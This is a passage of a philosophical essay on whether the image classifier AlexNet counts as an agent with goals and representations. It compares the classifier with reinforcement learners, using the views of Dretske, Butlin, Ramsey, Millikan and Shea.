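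The two positions are consistent if "artificial" describes abilities rather than whole machines. An artificial ability is then one that a designer installed rather than one that the machine learned. On this interpretation, a person can build a machine that later becomes intelligent but can't build intelligence into it. Dretske said something close to this in private correspondence, where he allowed that people could in principle create an artefact that acquired meaning of its own, though not one that had such meaning from the start.

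If this is what Dretske meant, his view of artificial intelligence does not exclude AlexNet. AlexNet's builders did not install its panda detector and would not have known how to write one as good. Butlin suggests that a requirement of this kind might help to explain why agency needs learning. He borrows Russell and Norvig's idea that an autonomous system is to some degree independent of its designers' knowledge. A trained AlexNet has a good deal of this independence, which a thermostat lacks.

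*Comments on can intelligence be artificial?* (1993), a published reply to Dretske, questions whether a state's history needs to exclude the system's makers even to this extent. The reply distinguishes between acquiring a state that represents something and already having a state that comes to represent something. Engineers could install states that represent nothing at first but will predictably come to represent something once the machine interacts with its surroundings. If that is possible, a built-in state can still come to represent something, and AlexNet is an easier case because its builders did not install the "panda" pattern.

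### How simple a learner can be

Lockery and Stich's study of the sea slug *Aplysia* shows how little Dretske's theory demands for the kind of thought he believes action requires. This matters for AlexNet, which might still seem too simple to have such thought. *Aplysia* pulls in its gill when something touches its siphon, a fleshy spout. Nerve cells that sense touch on the siphon connect directly to the cells that move the gill. In experiments that Lockery and Stich describe, researchers repeatedly paired the activity of one touch-sensing cell with a shock to the tail. Afterwards, activity in that cell produced a stronger withdrawal of the gill, while activity in an unpaired touch-sensing cell did not. Further studies traced the change to the connection between the touch-sensing cell and the cell that moves the gill.

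Here R is the activity of the touch-sensing cell, E is a touch on its part of the siphon, and B is a stronger withdrawal. The cell's activity correlates with touch, the slug learns to respond more strongly to it, and the response grows because the cell indicates the touch that came with the shock. A change in a single kind of connection is therefore enough to satisfy the conditions. Lockery and Stich also report that the only major difference Dretske saw between a sea slug's simple beliefs and a human's is that humans have many more, connected in much richer ways. If the slug meets the conditions, AlexNet can't be too simple to meet them.

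Lockery and Stich did not take this as a reason to credit slugs with beliefs like ours. They used one of Dretske's own examples to argue that his theory could not give a state precise enough content. Monarch butterflies usually taste foul because they store a poison from the milkweed they eat. A bird that eats some of them learns to avoid monarchs and also viceroys, a harmless species that looks the same. The state that makes the bird avoid them might represent poisonous monarchs, all monarchs, or both species. Dretske's answer should be poisonous monarchs, because only they produced the learning.

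Lockery and Stich reply that a rat that gets food for only some of its presses while the light is on surely learns about the light, not just about the flashes that bring food. But if the state represents everything that triggers it, it can never be wrong. They conclude that the theory cannot distinguish beliefs as finely as people do. Oedipus, for example, believed that Jocasta would be a good person to marry but did not believe that his mother would be, although Jocasta was his mother.

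The same problem affects AlexNet, whose pattern might represent pandas, pictures that someone labelled "panda", or whatever sets off the pattern, including a toy panda. But this is no reason to treat AlexNet differently from the bird. If action requires a belief as precise as Oedipus's, the bird's avoidance of butterflies is not an action either. If something less precise is enough for the bird, a defender of Dretske needs some other reason to exclude AlexNet.

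The best available reason comes from Rupert's stricter version of the theory, which requires that a state gain control of a movement because the movement succeeded. This excludes the conditioned slug, which got the shock whether or not it pulled in its gill. It probably excludes AlexNet too. A bird has to peck at a red pellet before it can learn that pecking is rewarded, but training can strengthen AlexNet's tendency to choose "panda" even when AlexNet has not chosen it. When AlexNet rates "bear" most probable for a picture of a panda, the label alone is enough to raise the weights to "panda".

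Rupert's requirement would exclude AlexNet as Krizhevsky and colleagues trained it, but not every image classifier. Suppose a similar network had to pick one label for each picture and learned only whether it was right. It would have to try "panda" before it could find out that "panda" was correct, and its successes would strengthen the connection. This network would meet Rupert's requirement and Dretske's three conditions. But its answer to one picture would have no effect on which picture came next, so Butlin would still deny that it was an agent.

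## The case that AlexNet has a function but no goal

Butlin would not call a classifier an agent even if it learned from its own successful guesses, because he thinks agents act for the sake of what their actions lead to. A rat runs down an empty corridor to reach the food round the corner, so running has instrumental value for the rat. AlexNet's training could never teach it to produce an output for that kind of reason.

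### The instrumental view

Butlin calls his proposal the instrumental view. On this view, an entity is an agent if and only if:

1. Some of its outputs depend on its inputs, and a process that includes learning explains why they do.
2. That process is sensitive to the instrumental value of outputs.

For Butlin, sensitivity has two requirements. First, the process must use information about "input-output-input contingencies", meaning which input tends to follow when the system responds to one input with a certain output. For example, turning left at a particular corner might bring a ladder into view. Second, the process must have the function of promoting a specific kind of feedback, such as points, over whole episodes.

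AlexNet meets the first clause, which is close to Dretske's theory. It fails the second, mainly on the part about contingencies, because no information about what follows an output ever enters its training. The training does promote a specific kind of feedback, a low loss, and the word "episode" could be stretched to cover a pass through the training set.

Butlin warns against treating the clauses as separate tests. He requires that a system learn to produce its outputs because they contribute to success over an episode. AlexNet has learned to respond selectively, but its outputs are not instrumental. A robot whose programmer wrote in an efficient route through a maze makes instrumental moves but has learned nothing. If an engineer installed AlexNet in this robot to name the objects it passes, the combined machine would have learned to respond selectively, and its moves would be means to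 reaching the exit. Yet it seems no closer to agency than its two parts were, because it still hasn't learned anything about what its moves lead to. Butlin's own example is a network that learns by supervised learning to copy a reinforcement learner's moves. The moves are useful, but the network didn't learn them because they were useful.

### How a reinforcement learner comes to value a move

In supervised learning, the feedback includes the correct output for each input, and the learner's outputs don't affect which input comes next. Butlin traces both features to the form of the training data, an unordered set of inputs paired with correct outputs. The learner has nothing to learn about the consequences of its outputs, because the correct label for a picture doesn't depend on which picture follows it.

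He contrasts AlexNet with DQN (Deep Q-Network), which Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues described in 2015. DQN reached human-level performance on Atari video games. Like AlexNet, it is a deep neural network that takes in pixels. Its outputs are the moves available to a human player, such as pressing a joystick button, and its reward is the change in the game score. It learned each game separately and lost its skill at one when it trained on another.

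DQN estimates Q(*s*, *a*), the total reward to expect from taking action *a* in state *s* and then choosing actions by the system's usual rule. It picks the action with the highest estimate, much as AlexNet's answer is the category with the highest probability. If someone supplied the true Q-values, DQN could learn them the way AlexNet learns labels. But DQN receives only the immediate change in the score, which is a poor guide to the value of a move whose reward comes later.

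Q-learning gets round this by using the system's own estimate of what it can earn from the next state. After each move, the algorithm calculates the temporal difference error:

R + γQ(*s′*, *a′*) − Q(*s*, *a*)

R is the reward just received, *s′* is the new state, and *a′* is the action with the highest estimated value there. The discount factor γ is usually a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The first two terms together are a new estimate of what the move was worth, and the last term is the old estimate. The algorithm moves the old estimate towards the new one by a fraction called the step size.

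A small example game starts in a hallway. The move "leave" gives 1 point and ends the game. The move "climb" gives no points but leads to an attic with a chest, where the move "open" gives 10 points and ends the game. γ is 0.9, the step size is 0.5, and every estimate starts at zero. When a move ends the game, there is no next state, so the middle term is zero.

| Move | Error | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
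| Leave, first try | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 | 0.5 |
| Leave, second try | 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Climb, first try | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |
| Open, first try | 10 + 0 − 0 = 10 | 5 |
| Climb, second try | 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 | 2.25 |
| Open, second try | 10 + 0 − 5 = 5 | 7.5 |

After one try of each route, leaving has a value of 0.5 and climbing has a value of 0. A system that always took the move with the higher value would now leave every time and never open the chest again, so reinforcement learners need to try some moves that look worse. After two tries of each route, climbing has a value of 2.25 and leaving 0.75. Climbing has never earned a point itself, but the first visit to the chest raised the value of opening it, which raised the value of climbing on the next visit. With more practice, the estimates approach 9 for climbing and 1 for leaving. In a longer game, credit for the chest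 would pass back through the earlier moves in the same way, one step at a time.

### Why AlexNet's training could not produce this preference

The preference for climbing comes entirely from the term γQ(*s′*, *a′*). If γ were zero, the error for climbing would be zero on every try, the value of climbing would stay at zero, and the system would prefer to leave, no matter how many times it had opened the chest.

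AlexNet's learning rule has no term for what happens after the network classifies a picture. The error signal depends only on the current picture and its label, and averaging the signals from many pictures adds no information about what followed any of them.

Butlin argues that AlexNet would lack a goal even if its outputs affected its inputs, because its training would not take those effects into account. Suppose the training program supplied ten easy pictures whenever AlexNet answered "bear" to a panda, and ten hard ones whenever it answered "panda". The panda picture's label would still be "panda", and nothing in the training would connect the easy pictures with the answer that brought them. Each adjustment would therefore make "bear" less likely for that picture, and AlexNet would gradually stop receiving the easy pictures. A reinforcement learner that earned a point for each correct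 answer could instead learn to answer "bear", giving up one point to gain several.

Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, sees less difference between the two kinds of learning. He defines supervised learning broadly, as learning driven by evaluative feedback, and argues that it underlies game-playing agents too. On his account, the main difference is how much work it takes to generate the feedback. The hallway game partly supports his view. Once Q-learning has calculated a target of 4.5 for climbing, moving the estimate towards 4.5 is much like moving AlexNet's output towards a label. However, Q-learning calculated the 4.5 from the value of being in the attic, so information about consequences enters when the feedback is generated. Butlin could accept Rothschild's description and still say that generating feedback in this way is what distinguishes agents from non-agents.

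### Other ways of learning what outputs lead to

Q-learning is "model-free", meaning that it stores the values of actions but not the states they lead to. Butlin argues that "model-based" learning also produces agents. His example is R-Max, an algorithm that Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz published in 2002. R-Max keeps one table of the predicted next state for each action in each state, and another of the predicted reward in each state. To choose an action, it calculates the total predicted reward of every possible sequence of actions up to a fixed length and takes the first action of the best sequence.

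In the hallway game, once the tables cover both routes, looking two moves ahead gives 10 points for climbing and 1 for leaving. Looking only one move ahead gives 0 for climbing and 1 for leaving, so the system would leave. The instrumental choice therefore depends on reasoning as well as learning. R-Max learns where the moves lead, then searches forward through what it has learned. Q-learning reaches the same choice by passing credit for the reward back to earlier moves.

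Monte Carlo control is a less obvious case. It works only for tasks that end and that the system can repeat. The system plays many games under a fixed policy, which is a rule for choosing moves. It records the total reward that followed each move in each state, averages these totals, changes the policy to favour moves with higher averages, and starts again. Suppose the attic also has a window through which the player can leave with nothing, and the first policy opens the chest half the time. Climbing then averages 5 points and leaving averages 1, so the next policy favours climbing.

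This system has no record that climbing leads to the attic, but the result of climbing affected the totals, and the totals changed the policy. Butlin counts this as influence by information about instrumental relationships, so Monte Carlo control is enough for agency. On this generous use of "information", an agent's learning has to respond to the consequences of its outputs, but the agent need not represent those consequences.

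*Agency as a functional kind* (*Mind & Language*, 2026) takes a stricter view, on which the essential property of agency is the ability to build counterfactual models of the outcomes of one's actions. DQN might well fail this test because its values, unlike R-Max's tables, can't show where a different move would have led. AlexNet would fail too, since it models pictures and not the results of its own outputs.

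Butlin also denies that foresight without learning makes a system an agent. If a programmer supplies a complete model of the hallway game, a planning program can find the chest on its first attempt, but it has learned nothing and has little independence from what its programmer knew. Butlin also excludes most systems that solve bandit problems, because in these problems the learner's choices never change the situation it faces.

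A planner is harder to place if it has a supplied model of the game but uses a learned classifier, much like AlexNet, to identify which room it is in from the screen. Its moves result from a process that includes learning and is sensitive to where moves lead, so it seems to satisfy the wording of both clauses. But it has learned only to recognize rooms. Butlin's explanation of the clauses excludes it, because he says there that it is crucial for the learning process to be sensitive to instrumental value. R-Max still passes on this reading, because it learns where moves lead. The explanation is therefore a better statement of his view than the two clauses.

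### From functions to goals

Butlin also wants the difference in training to explain why we judge a weak heart and a foolish move by different standards. Both are failures, but only the foolish move is a failure to pursue a goal.

The argument starts from the selected-effects theory of function, a mainstream view in the philosophy of biology. On this theory, the function of an organism's part is whatever natural selection favoured it for doing. The heart's function, for example, is to pump blood.

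Not everything that persists because of its effects has a function. In an example by the philosopher Christopher Boorse, a leak in a gas hose persists because the gas poisons anyone who comes to mend it, but poisoning people is not the leak's function. Nicholas Shea excludes such cases by listing the processes that create functions, including natural selection and learning from feedback. Shea needs functions for a theory of representation, but Butlin borrows only the idea that learning can create them.

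Learning resembles natural selection in the ways that matter here. Both preserve features because of their effects, can build complex adaptations bit by bit, and help a system bring about a result reliably when conditions vary. In Butlin's general scheme, each process involves an entity whose features can change, an environment, inputs from that environment, outputs that affect it, and feedback that determines which features last. In natural selection, the entity is a population and its features are the traits of organisms, while in AlexNet's case they are the network and combinations of its weights. AlexNet fits the scheme a little awkwardly, because its outputs affect nothing in the training environment except the feedback. But training did preserve the weights that lead from the "panda" pattern to the "panda" output because they produced that output for pictures of pandas. Doing so is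 therefore their function, and they fail at it when they produce the "panda" output for a picture of a bear.

A goal requires a more specific kind of history than a function does. In reinforcement learning, the feedback includes the next input as well as the reward. The system stores information about how inputs relate to later feedback, and uses it to change itself in ways that usually bring more reward. One can then explain a particular output by what it contributes to the whole episode, for example by saying that the system climbed because climbing leads to the chest. Butlin attributes functions to the system's parts but the goal to the whole system, because only the whole system interacts with the environment over an episode.

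Classifying images is a function of AlexNet as a whole, however, so a function does not become a goal just by belonging to the whole system. It matters more whether moves are judged by their results over a whole episode. In the hallway game, leaving earns a point immediately but is a bad move because it gives up ten. AlexNet's outputs can't be criticized in this way, because if an output matches its label, nothing else can make it a mistake.

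### Whether AlexNet's lack of a goal is argued for or assumed

When Butlin first says that AlexNet pursues no goal, he gives no real argument for it. He appeals to how people would naturally describe AlexNet and to the example of the heart, which shows only that having a function is not enough for having a goal. His later account of goals makes having a goal equivalent to being an agent. He also says he wants an account that vindicates the initial impression that reinforcement learners are agents and classifiers are not. Because his definition is made to fit that impression, it gives people who doubt the impression no independent reason to accept it.

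It is reasonable to shape a definition around clear cases and then test it on others. Butlin names a suitable test. His account would gain support if it implied that most animals are agents, while most other organisms, populations and parts of organisms are not. He leaves this test to later work, and even the bird that learned to peck at red pellets is not a straightforward case. If each peck were rewarded at once and had no effect on what the bird met next, learning to peck at red would be no more instrumental than learning to label pandas. The bird presumably qualifies because it has to approach and seize a pellet before it can swallow it. If so, it differs from AlexNet because of a sequence of movements that Dretske's conditions never mention.

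The way machine learning researchers talk gives Butlin little support. *Think carefully before calling RL policies agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that researchers were calling reinforcement learners' policies "agents" as early as 1995, before deep learning, so the name was not based on studying what such training does to a deep network. The post grants that reinforcement learning's success in games and robotics, which seem to require autonomous action, is weak evidence that the name fits.

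Kasirzadeh and McGeer, in *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems*, reach a conclusion similar to Butlin's by a different argument. They distinguish abilities, which an agent acquires by practice, from mere dispositions, such as a vase's fragility, and argue that reinforcement learners can have abilities. But they contrast reinforcement learners with systems that follow rules of classical logic, so their argument does not show that supervised learners lack abilities. For them, practice means intentionally producing rough versions of a performance and reshaping them in response to feedback. Apart from the word "intentionally", this describes AlexNet's training fairly well.

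The most direct objection is that AlexNet has the goal of classifying pictures correctly. Butlin would be arguing in a circle if he replied that only agents have goals and AlexNet is not an agent. A better reply is that a goal is an end, something one might do other things to achieve. When AlexNet outputs "panda" for a picture of a panda, that output is the correct classification, not a means to it. And where giving one wrong answer would bring many more right ones, as with the easy pictures, training pushes AlexNet away from the wrong answer. So training selects each output for matching the label of its picture, not for helping AlexNet get as many pictures right as possible. Saying that AlexNet has the function of classifying images already covers this.

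This reply is not circular, because it assumes something about goals but nothing about whether AlexNet is an agent. Someone could reject the assumption by pointing to a child naming animals on flashcards, who seems to have the goal of getting each one right although no answer affects the next card. But the child can lean closer or ask to see the card again, and would do so to get it right. AlexNet has no way to improve its chances with a picture, so the comparison favours the assumption.

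A forum post, *Feedback is central to agency*, suggests another reason that does not depend on Butlin's definition. The post links agency to devices whose behaviour depends on the consequences of their own behaviour, so that they steer the larger system around them towards a target in many different environments. It contrasts these with feed-forward control, as in a car that follows a fixed list of turns. A trained AlexNet responds to each picture and gets no feedback, whereas DQN's next screen depends partly on its last move. This difference does not depend on how either system learned. However, the same test also counts a thermostat as an agent, because it heats a room until the room is warm enough and then stops. Excluding the thermostat means bringing back Dretske's requirement of learning, and the result is close to the instrumental view.

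Looser accounts of goals are less clear about AlexNet. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, says that a system has a goal when there are states that it aims for in many situations and tries to maintain when something disturbs them. Following Daniel Dennett, he means only that attributing the goal helps us predict, understand or control what the system does. He denies that a pocket calculator has the goal of calculating correctly, because there is no state it keeps seeking or maintaining. Yet he allows that sufficiently complex language models have the goal of predicting text accurately. AlexNet gives an answer and stops, like the calculator, but it learned from examples to match the right answer, like the language model. Dung's reason for excluding the calculator seems to exclude AlexNet too, but then it is hard to see why it doesn't also exclude a model that predicts one word at a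 time.

Perhaps no single verdict is correct. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that any measurement of a system's agency is relative to a frame of reference. If this is right, Butlin's denial holds relative to a frame in which only results over episodes count as goals, and he would need to defend his choice of frame as well as his description of AlexNet.

### How Butlin's later work refines the view

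The 2022 article distinguishes only between agents and everything else. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, which appeared in a 2024 issue of *Mind & Language*, assumes that there are several forms of agency. Artificial reinforcement learners meet plausible conditions for the minimal form. Those that search forward through a model of their environment can also do something that Butlin thinks one may reasonably call acting for reasons.

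According to the argument Dung reports, these systems represent facts that count in favour of their actions, given their goals, and act on those facts. This distinguishes R-Max from a Q-learner, though the earlier article treats them alike. In the hallway game, R-Max has a record that climbing leads to the attic and that the attic offers 10 points, which looks like a reason to climb, whereas a Q-learner has only the number 2.25.

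Dung objects that this shows only what psychologists call goal-directed control, in which a system calculates the value of an action from separate representations of its outcome and of how good that outcome is. He thinks acting for reasons also requires the system to have beliefs of its own, and perhaps to be able to reflect on its reasons and endorse or revise them. Their dispute is about systems that already do much more than AlexNet. Dung largely follows Butlin on the more basic matter, and treats a learned sensitivity to instrumental value as the minimal form of planning.

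Since 2022, Butlin has also worded the basic requirement in a way that treats having goals and interacting with an environment as separate requirements. Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, stipulated that systems are agents if they "pursue goals through interaction with an environment" (quoted in *Agency in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, 2025). Even if AlexNet had the goal of classifying correctly, it would meet this condition only if it pursued that goal through interaction, and its outputs never affect its inputs. However, the stipulation gives only a sufficient condition, so a system that fails it might still be an agent on other grounds.

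The course slides *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?* report a criterion for agency from Butlin's 2024 paper on language agents. Under this criterion, an agent is an entity that can produce outputs that may be explained by its sensitivity to instrumental value. A system has this sensitivity if it modifies itself in response to information about goals, and this makes it more likely to produce outputs that serve those goals through interactions of several steps. The slides list image classifiers among the systems this criterion excludes, because they merely learn functions from inputs to outputs.

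If the slides are accurate, the new wording makes circularity a more serious threat. The 2022 version defined sensitivity by "a specific form of feedback" and then used sensitivity to define goals. The later version mentions goals in the definition of sensitivity, so we have to know a system's goals before we can ask whether it is sensitive to instrumental value. DQN's obvious candidate for a goal is a high score. AlexNet's nearest candidate is a low loss, and training does modify AlexNet in response to information about its loss. If that counts as a goal, the requirement of several steps would have to be enough on its own to exclude AlexNet.

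## The case that AlexNet's internal states do not represent

Under Dretske's theory, AlexNet's "panda" pattern is a representation because it indicates pandas and learning gave it control of an output for that reason. The philosopher William Ramsey denies that this is enough. If he is right, AlexNet could meet all three of Dretske's conditions and still have no internal state that represents a panda.

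### Ramsey's job description challenge

Ramsey's *Representation Reconsidered* (2007) asks what a state has to do to be a representation at all, whereas most philosophers who write about representation ask how a state gets its content. Philosophers now call Ramsey's question the job description challenge. Tonneau's review of the book, *Metaphor and Truth* (2011), quotes Ramsey's comparison with a theorist who claims that some organ contains a pump. When someone asks how the structure pumps, the theorist answers that it absorbs a chemical and does nothing else. A pump has to move material from one place to another, so the structure sounds more like a sponge, and it is false to call it a pump. Similarly, anyone who calls a state a representation has to show that it does what a representation has to do.

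Ramsey gets his idea of what a representation does from ordinary examples such as maps and pictures. Driftwood on an empty beach might happen to lie in the shape of a map to a nearby lake, but it represents nothing until someone uses it to find the lake.

Ramsey then considers receptors, his term for states that respond reliably to some condition. Every effect carries some information about its causes, so responding reliably can't be enough to make a state a representation. Dretske therefore required that the state also have the function of responding to that condition. Ramsey's counterexample is the firing pin in a gun. When someone pulls the trigger, the pin moves and sets off the cartridge. Engineers put it there to connect the two events, but it doesn't represent the pulling of the trigger. Ramsey also imagines planting a tree in his garden for shade. The length of its shadow depends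 on the position of the sun, and he planted the tree because of that dependence, but he doesn't use the shadow to tell where the sun is.

AlexNet's "panda" pattern looks much like the firing pin. Pictures of pandas produce it, it raises the score for "panda", and training kept this arrangement because the pattern correlates with pandas. None of this requires the pattern to stand for anything. It might be only a relay between the picture and the answer.

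AlexNet's accuracy doesn't show that its internal states represent anything. Researchers who model the mind with neural networks sometimes say that a network tacitly represents a category if it responds differently to members and non-members. Ramsey objects that this only restates the network's dispositions. By the same standard, a photocopier would know how to collate paper, and a vase would represent the fact that it will break if hit hard.

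Ramsey does accept some internal representations. He is most confident about models that match the structure of something else and that a system uses in place of that thing while solving a problem. A rat, for example, could use an internal map of a maze to find its way. AlexNet partly meets this requirement, since similar things produce similar patterns in its late layers, and a picture whose pattern is close to those of known pandas will tend to get the same answer. But AlexNet calculates that answer in one pass, with no process that explores the arrangement of patterns as the rat might explore its map.

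AlexNet differs from the gun, however, because pictures with very different pixel values can produce the "panda" pattern, whereas only one kind of push moves the firing pin. Those pictures are alike in showing pandas. *Evaluating Neural Representations* (2024) makes a similar point in defence of neuroscientists who say that cells in the visual system represent edges or faces. It argues that the object in the environment explains such a cell's response better than any of the many steps between the object and the cell. This is a good reason to mention pandas when explaining AlexNet's pattern. Ramsey could accept it and reply that a mere relay can respond to something as complicated as a panda.

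### Neuroscience and machine learning

Neuroscientists face the same challenge when they claim that a cell represents a stimulus because it responds reliably to it. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024) tried to formalise the evidence for such claims using information theory in *Desiderata of evidence for representation in neuroscience*. John Krakauer and Ramsey criticise this approach in a recent special issue of *Philosophy and the Mind Sciences*. According to the summary by the issue's editors, Sprevak and Fallon, in *Intro to the Symposium*, they argue that neuroscientists would explain and predict just as much if they treated the cell as a "causal mediator", a link in the chain from stimulus to response. They argue that better evidence would include how higher-level computations "consume" the cell's activity.

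AlexNet fits the first part of this argument well. Anyone who has its weights can calculate its exact output probabilities from the 4,096 activities that a picture produces in the last layer before the output. Adding that the activities mean "panda" doesn't improve the prediction. But the same would be true of a human brain if scientists knew enough about its cells. Ramsey himself grants that a physical description of a system never strictly needs to mention representations. So being able to explain AlexNet's output without mentioning content doesn't show that its states have none. Only the second part of the argument, about how later processes use a state, could separate AlexNet from a brain.

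*Mental Representation Without Neural Representation*, a preprint that criticises the same paper, accepts that cognitive representations exist at higher levels of analysis and denies only that there is compelling evidence for neural ones. Krakauer takes a more restrictive view in an abstract of his own, where he reserves representation mainly for deliberate thought, such as contemplating black holes. He holds that most intelligent behaviour happens without it, and writes that an arctic fox survives without worrying about what ice is. By this standard, neither AlexNet nor a bird pecking at pellets represents anything.

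Machine learning researchers often call the activity in a network's layers "representations". In the same special issue, Nina Poth and Annika Schuster warn against assuming that they mean what cognitive scientists mean by the word. Sprevak and Fallon report that Poth and Schuster find the AI concept fundamentally different from those used in cognitive science and scientific modelling with respect to semantic content, the ability to misrepresent, and use.

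*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes a common usage in machine learning on which any state that carries information about something represents it. A person's heart rate, for example, represents how excited the person is. On this usage, a representation can't be wrong. Someone who puts on glasses that swap left and right will at first reach left for things on the right, even though their visual states carry as much information about where things are as before. Similarly, a network that answered "bear" to every panda and "panda" to every bear would carry as much information about the two animals as one that got them all right.

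Researchers' talk of representations is therefore weak evidence that AlexNet has them in Dretske's sense. But Poth and Schuster's conclusion is about a concept, so AlexNet's states might still satisfy a stricter concept than the one its engineers have in mind.

AlexNet's internal states do meet a somewhat stricter standard for representation. Baker and colleagues distinguish carrying information from carrying it in a form that later processes can use, and both of these from actual use. The signals leaving the eye carry information about what someone is looking at, but the brain has to process them further before a simple readout could identify the object. The same is true of the pixels AlexNet receives. By the last layer before the output, one set of weighted sums can extract this information, and AlexNet's output layer does extract it. The "panda" pattern therefore has a real causal role,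 but so does a gun's firing pin, which doesn't represent anything.

Some philosophers think Ramsey sets the standard too high. Poldrack (2020), in *The physics of representation*, argues that the states of artificial networks do meet his challenge. Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa, in *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation*, reply that nobody yet knows which properties will explain cognition, so scientists should not be so sure that mere causal detectors aren't representations. This is sensible advice for a science at an early stage and a reason to keep using the word "representation" freely, but it is not a reason to think that AlexNet's pattern has content.

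### Whether people lend AlexNet its content

A sceptic could also grant that "panda" means something when AlexNet outputs it, but say that all the meaning comes from people, because online workers chose the labels and people read the answers. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, partly supports this view, although he thinks that deep networks do represent. He argues that people take the numbers in the input and output layers to denote things in the world. He finds no general justification for believing that particular units or groups of units in the layers between them stand for particular aspects of what the network models.

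The charge is clearly right about the names of the categories. If someone swapped the names "panda" and "teapot" on AlexNet's list of outputs after training, it would label pandas as teapots, although nothing in the network had changed. The link between an output unit and an English word is a convention that people can change whenever they like.

If the names "panda" and "teapot" were swapped on AlexNet's outputs, the same internal pattern would still occur for pictures of pandas and not for pictures of teapots. So the way people read the output can't explain why the pattern responds to pandas. The names also don't explain why the pattern has content, if it does.

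The labels used in training, however, did affect the pattern. If the workers had put pandas and bears in a single category, AlexNet would have been less likely to develop states that distinguish the two. But the experimenter also decided what the rat in the box would learn, and on Dretske's theory the rat's state still acquired a function of its own. Anyone who claims that the content of AlexNet's states is borrowed therefore has to explain why training couldn't give those states functions of their own too.

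### What in AlexNet would use the pattern

Theories on which AlexNet does represent usually appeal to functions and use. In the philosopher Ruth Millikan's 1984 version, a representation needs a consumer, meaning a part of the system or another organism that uses the state to guide what it does. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, explain the general idea that content depends on both what produces a state and what the system is set up to do with it.

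Suppose a bird's call makes the rest of its flock dive for cover. Diving helps only when a hawk is near, and that benefit is why the flock responds to the call. On a theory like Millikan's, the flock is the call's consumer, and the call means that there is a hawk, even though passing shadows set off most of the calls.

The consumer of AlexNet's internal states could be the people who read its answers, but then the content would again be borrowed from them. It could be the training program, but AlexNet can go on classifying pictures without it. That leaves the last layer, whose weights training adjusted so that this pattern would lead to the answer "panda", which was correct only when the picture showed a panda. If training can create functions as evolution does, the last layer is roughly the kind of consumer Millikan requires, and the pattern misrepresents when a toy panda sets it off.

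Ramsey would presumably ask why the cartridge doesn't then count as a consumer of the firing pin's movement. One answer is that the last layer combines many signals rather than just passing on a push. Each unit in the layer below has a separate weight for each of the 1,000 categories. A unit that responds to black and white patches might raise the scores for both "panda" and "zebra" while lowering the score for "brown bear", and which category scores highest also depends on what the other units are doing.

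This flexibility resembles a condition that Zina Ward, according to Sprevak and Fallon, proposes for states such as motor commands. She argues that such a state represents, rather than merely triggering something, only if the way it brings about its outcome is separable from any one behaviour. A single unit in AlexNet comes closer to meeting this condition than the whole "panda" pattern does, because the pattern leads to only one answer.

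Krakauer and Ramsey's requirement that higher-level computations consume a representation creates a similar problem. Only one layer follows the "panda" pattern, whereas the responses of the first layer's edge filters go through seven more layers and contribute to almost everything AlexNet does. So if any state in AlexNet meets the requirement, it is more likely to be an early one, which would represent something like an edge. But the argument that AlexNet acts when it outputs "panda" depends on the late pattern, and the case that higher-level computations consume that pattern is weaker.

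### Shea's account of content

Nicholas Shea's account in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) is more favourable to the view that AlexNet represents, because it allows learning to create the functions on which content depends. His definitions, as quoted in Egan's *Content is pragmatic* (2020), begin with task functions. These are outputs that a system produces robustly and that have been stabilised by evolution, by learning, or by helping an organism survive. Deliberate design can take the place of stabilisation. An internal state represents a condition if it carries information about that condition, the system processes the state according to an algorithm, and this information explains how the system performs its task.

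| What Shea requires | What AlexNet has |
|---|---|
| The same output for a range of inputs | "Panda" for pictures with very different pixels |
| The same output in a range of external conditions | "Panda" whether the animal is in snow or up a tree, though only in pictures |
| Something that stabilises the output | Feedback from labels |
| Internal states with usable information | Late patterns that correlate with the animal in the picture |
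| An algorithm that works on those states | Weighted sums from one layer to the next |

Shea discusses a case very like AlexNet. Rupert (2021) retells it in a simpler form in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, a commentary with the same title as Shea's book. People learn to sort pictures into two kinds, and as they learn, they develop internal units that respond to particular pictures. The units form two clusters, each of which causes one of the two answers. The correlation between units and pictures helps explain why people often sort correctly. Sorting correctly brings a reward, which entrenches this way of sorting. On Shea's account, the units therefore represent the pictures they correspond to.

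AlexNet differs from these people in how success affects its later responses. Shea says that learning stabilises an output if producing it contributes, through learning, to the system's disposition to produce it. When someone sorts a picture correctly and gets a reward, the success strengthens the response. AlexNet's weights to "panda" change most when it does badly. When it misclassified the panda in the example, training raised one weight by 0.0038. If the network had already given "panda" a probability of 0.9, the same weight would have risen by only 0.0005. Success leaves the weights nearly unchanged, so it doesn't strengthen the response in the way a reward does.

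Even so, success helps explain why the response lasts, because training keeps changing weights that produce wrong answers and mostly leaves unchanged those that produce right ones. That seems to be enough for stabilisation, if stabilisation means that an output persists because of its results. On a stricter reading of Shea's definition, successful outputs must themselves strengthen the disposition, and AlexNet would then have no task function through learning.

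AlexNet would still have a function through design, because its builders intended it to classify images. But this would bring back the charge that its content is borrowed. As Rupert notes, Shea mostly sets aside functions that people assign to a system, because assigning them depends on intentions that already have content. So on Shea's account, whether AlexNet has content of its own depends largely on whether correction by labels counts as stabilisation through learning.

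AlexNet may also fail the requirement about external conditions. Shea's task functions usually involve effects in the outside world, such as a frog catching its prey, but AlexNet produces only a list of numbers. Its task does involve the world in one respect, since whether "panda" is correct depends on what was in front of the camera. Connecting AlexNet to the motor on the zoo's gate would give it a clearer effect on the world without changing the "panda" pattern.

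Rupert himself doubts that content has to depend on success. Cognitive scientists explain many things that people do neither well nor badly, such as ruffling a loved one's hair while walking past, and their explanations often mention representations. He thinks the thing to explain is why behaviour differs from what chance would predict. If this view affects the case at all, it supports the claim that AlexNet represents, because AlexNet's answers are very far from chance and the correlations inside it help to explain why.

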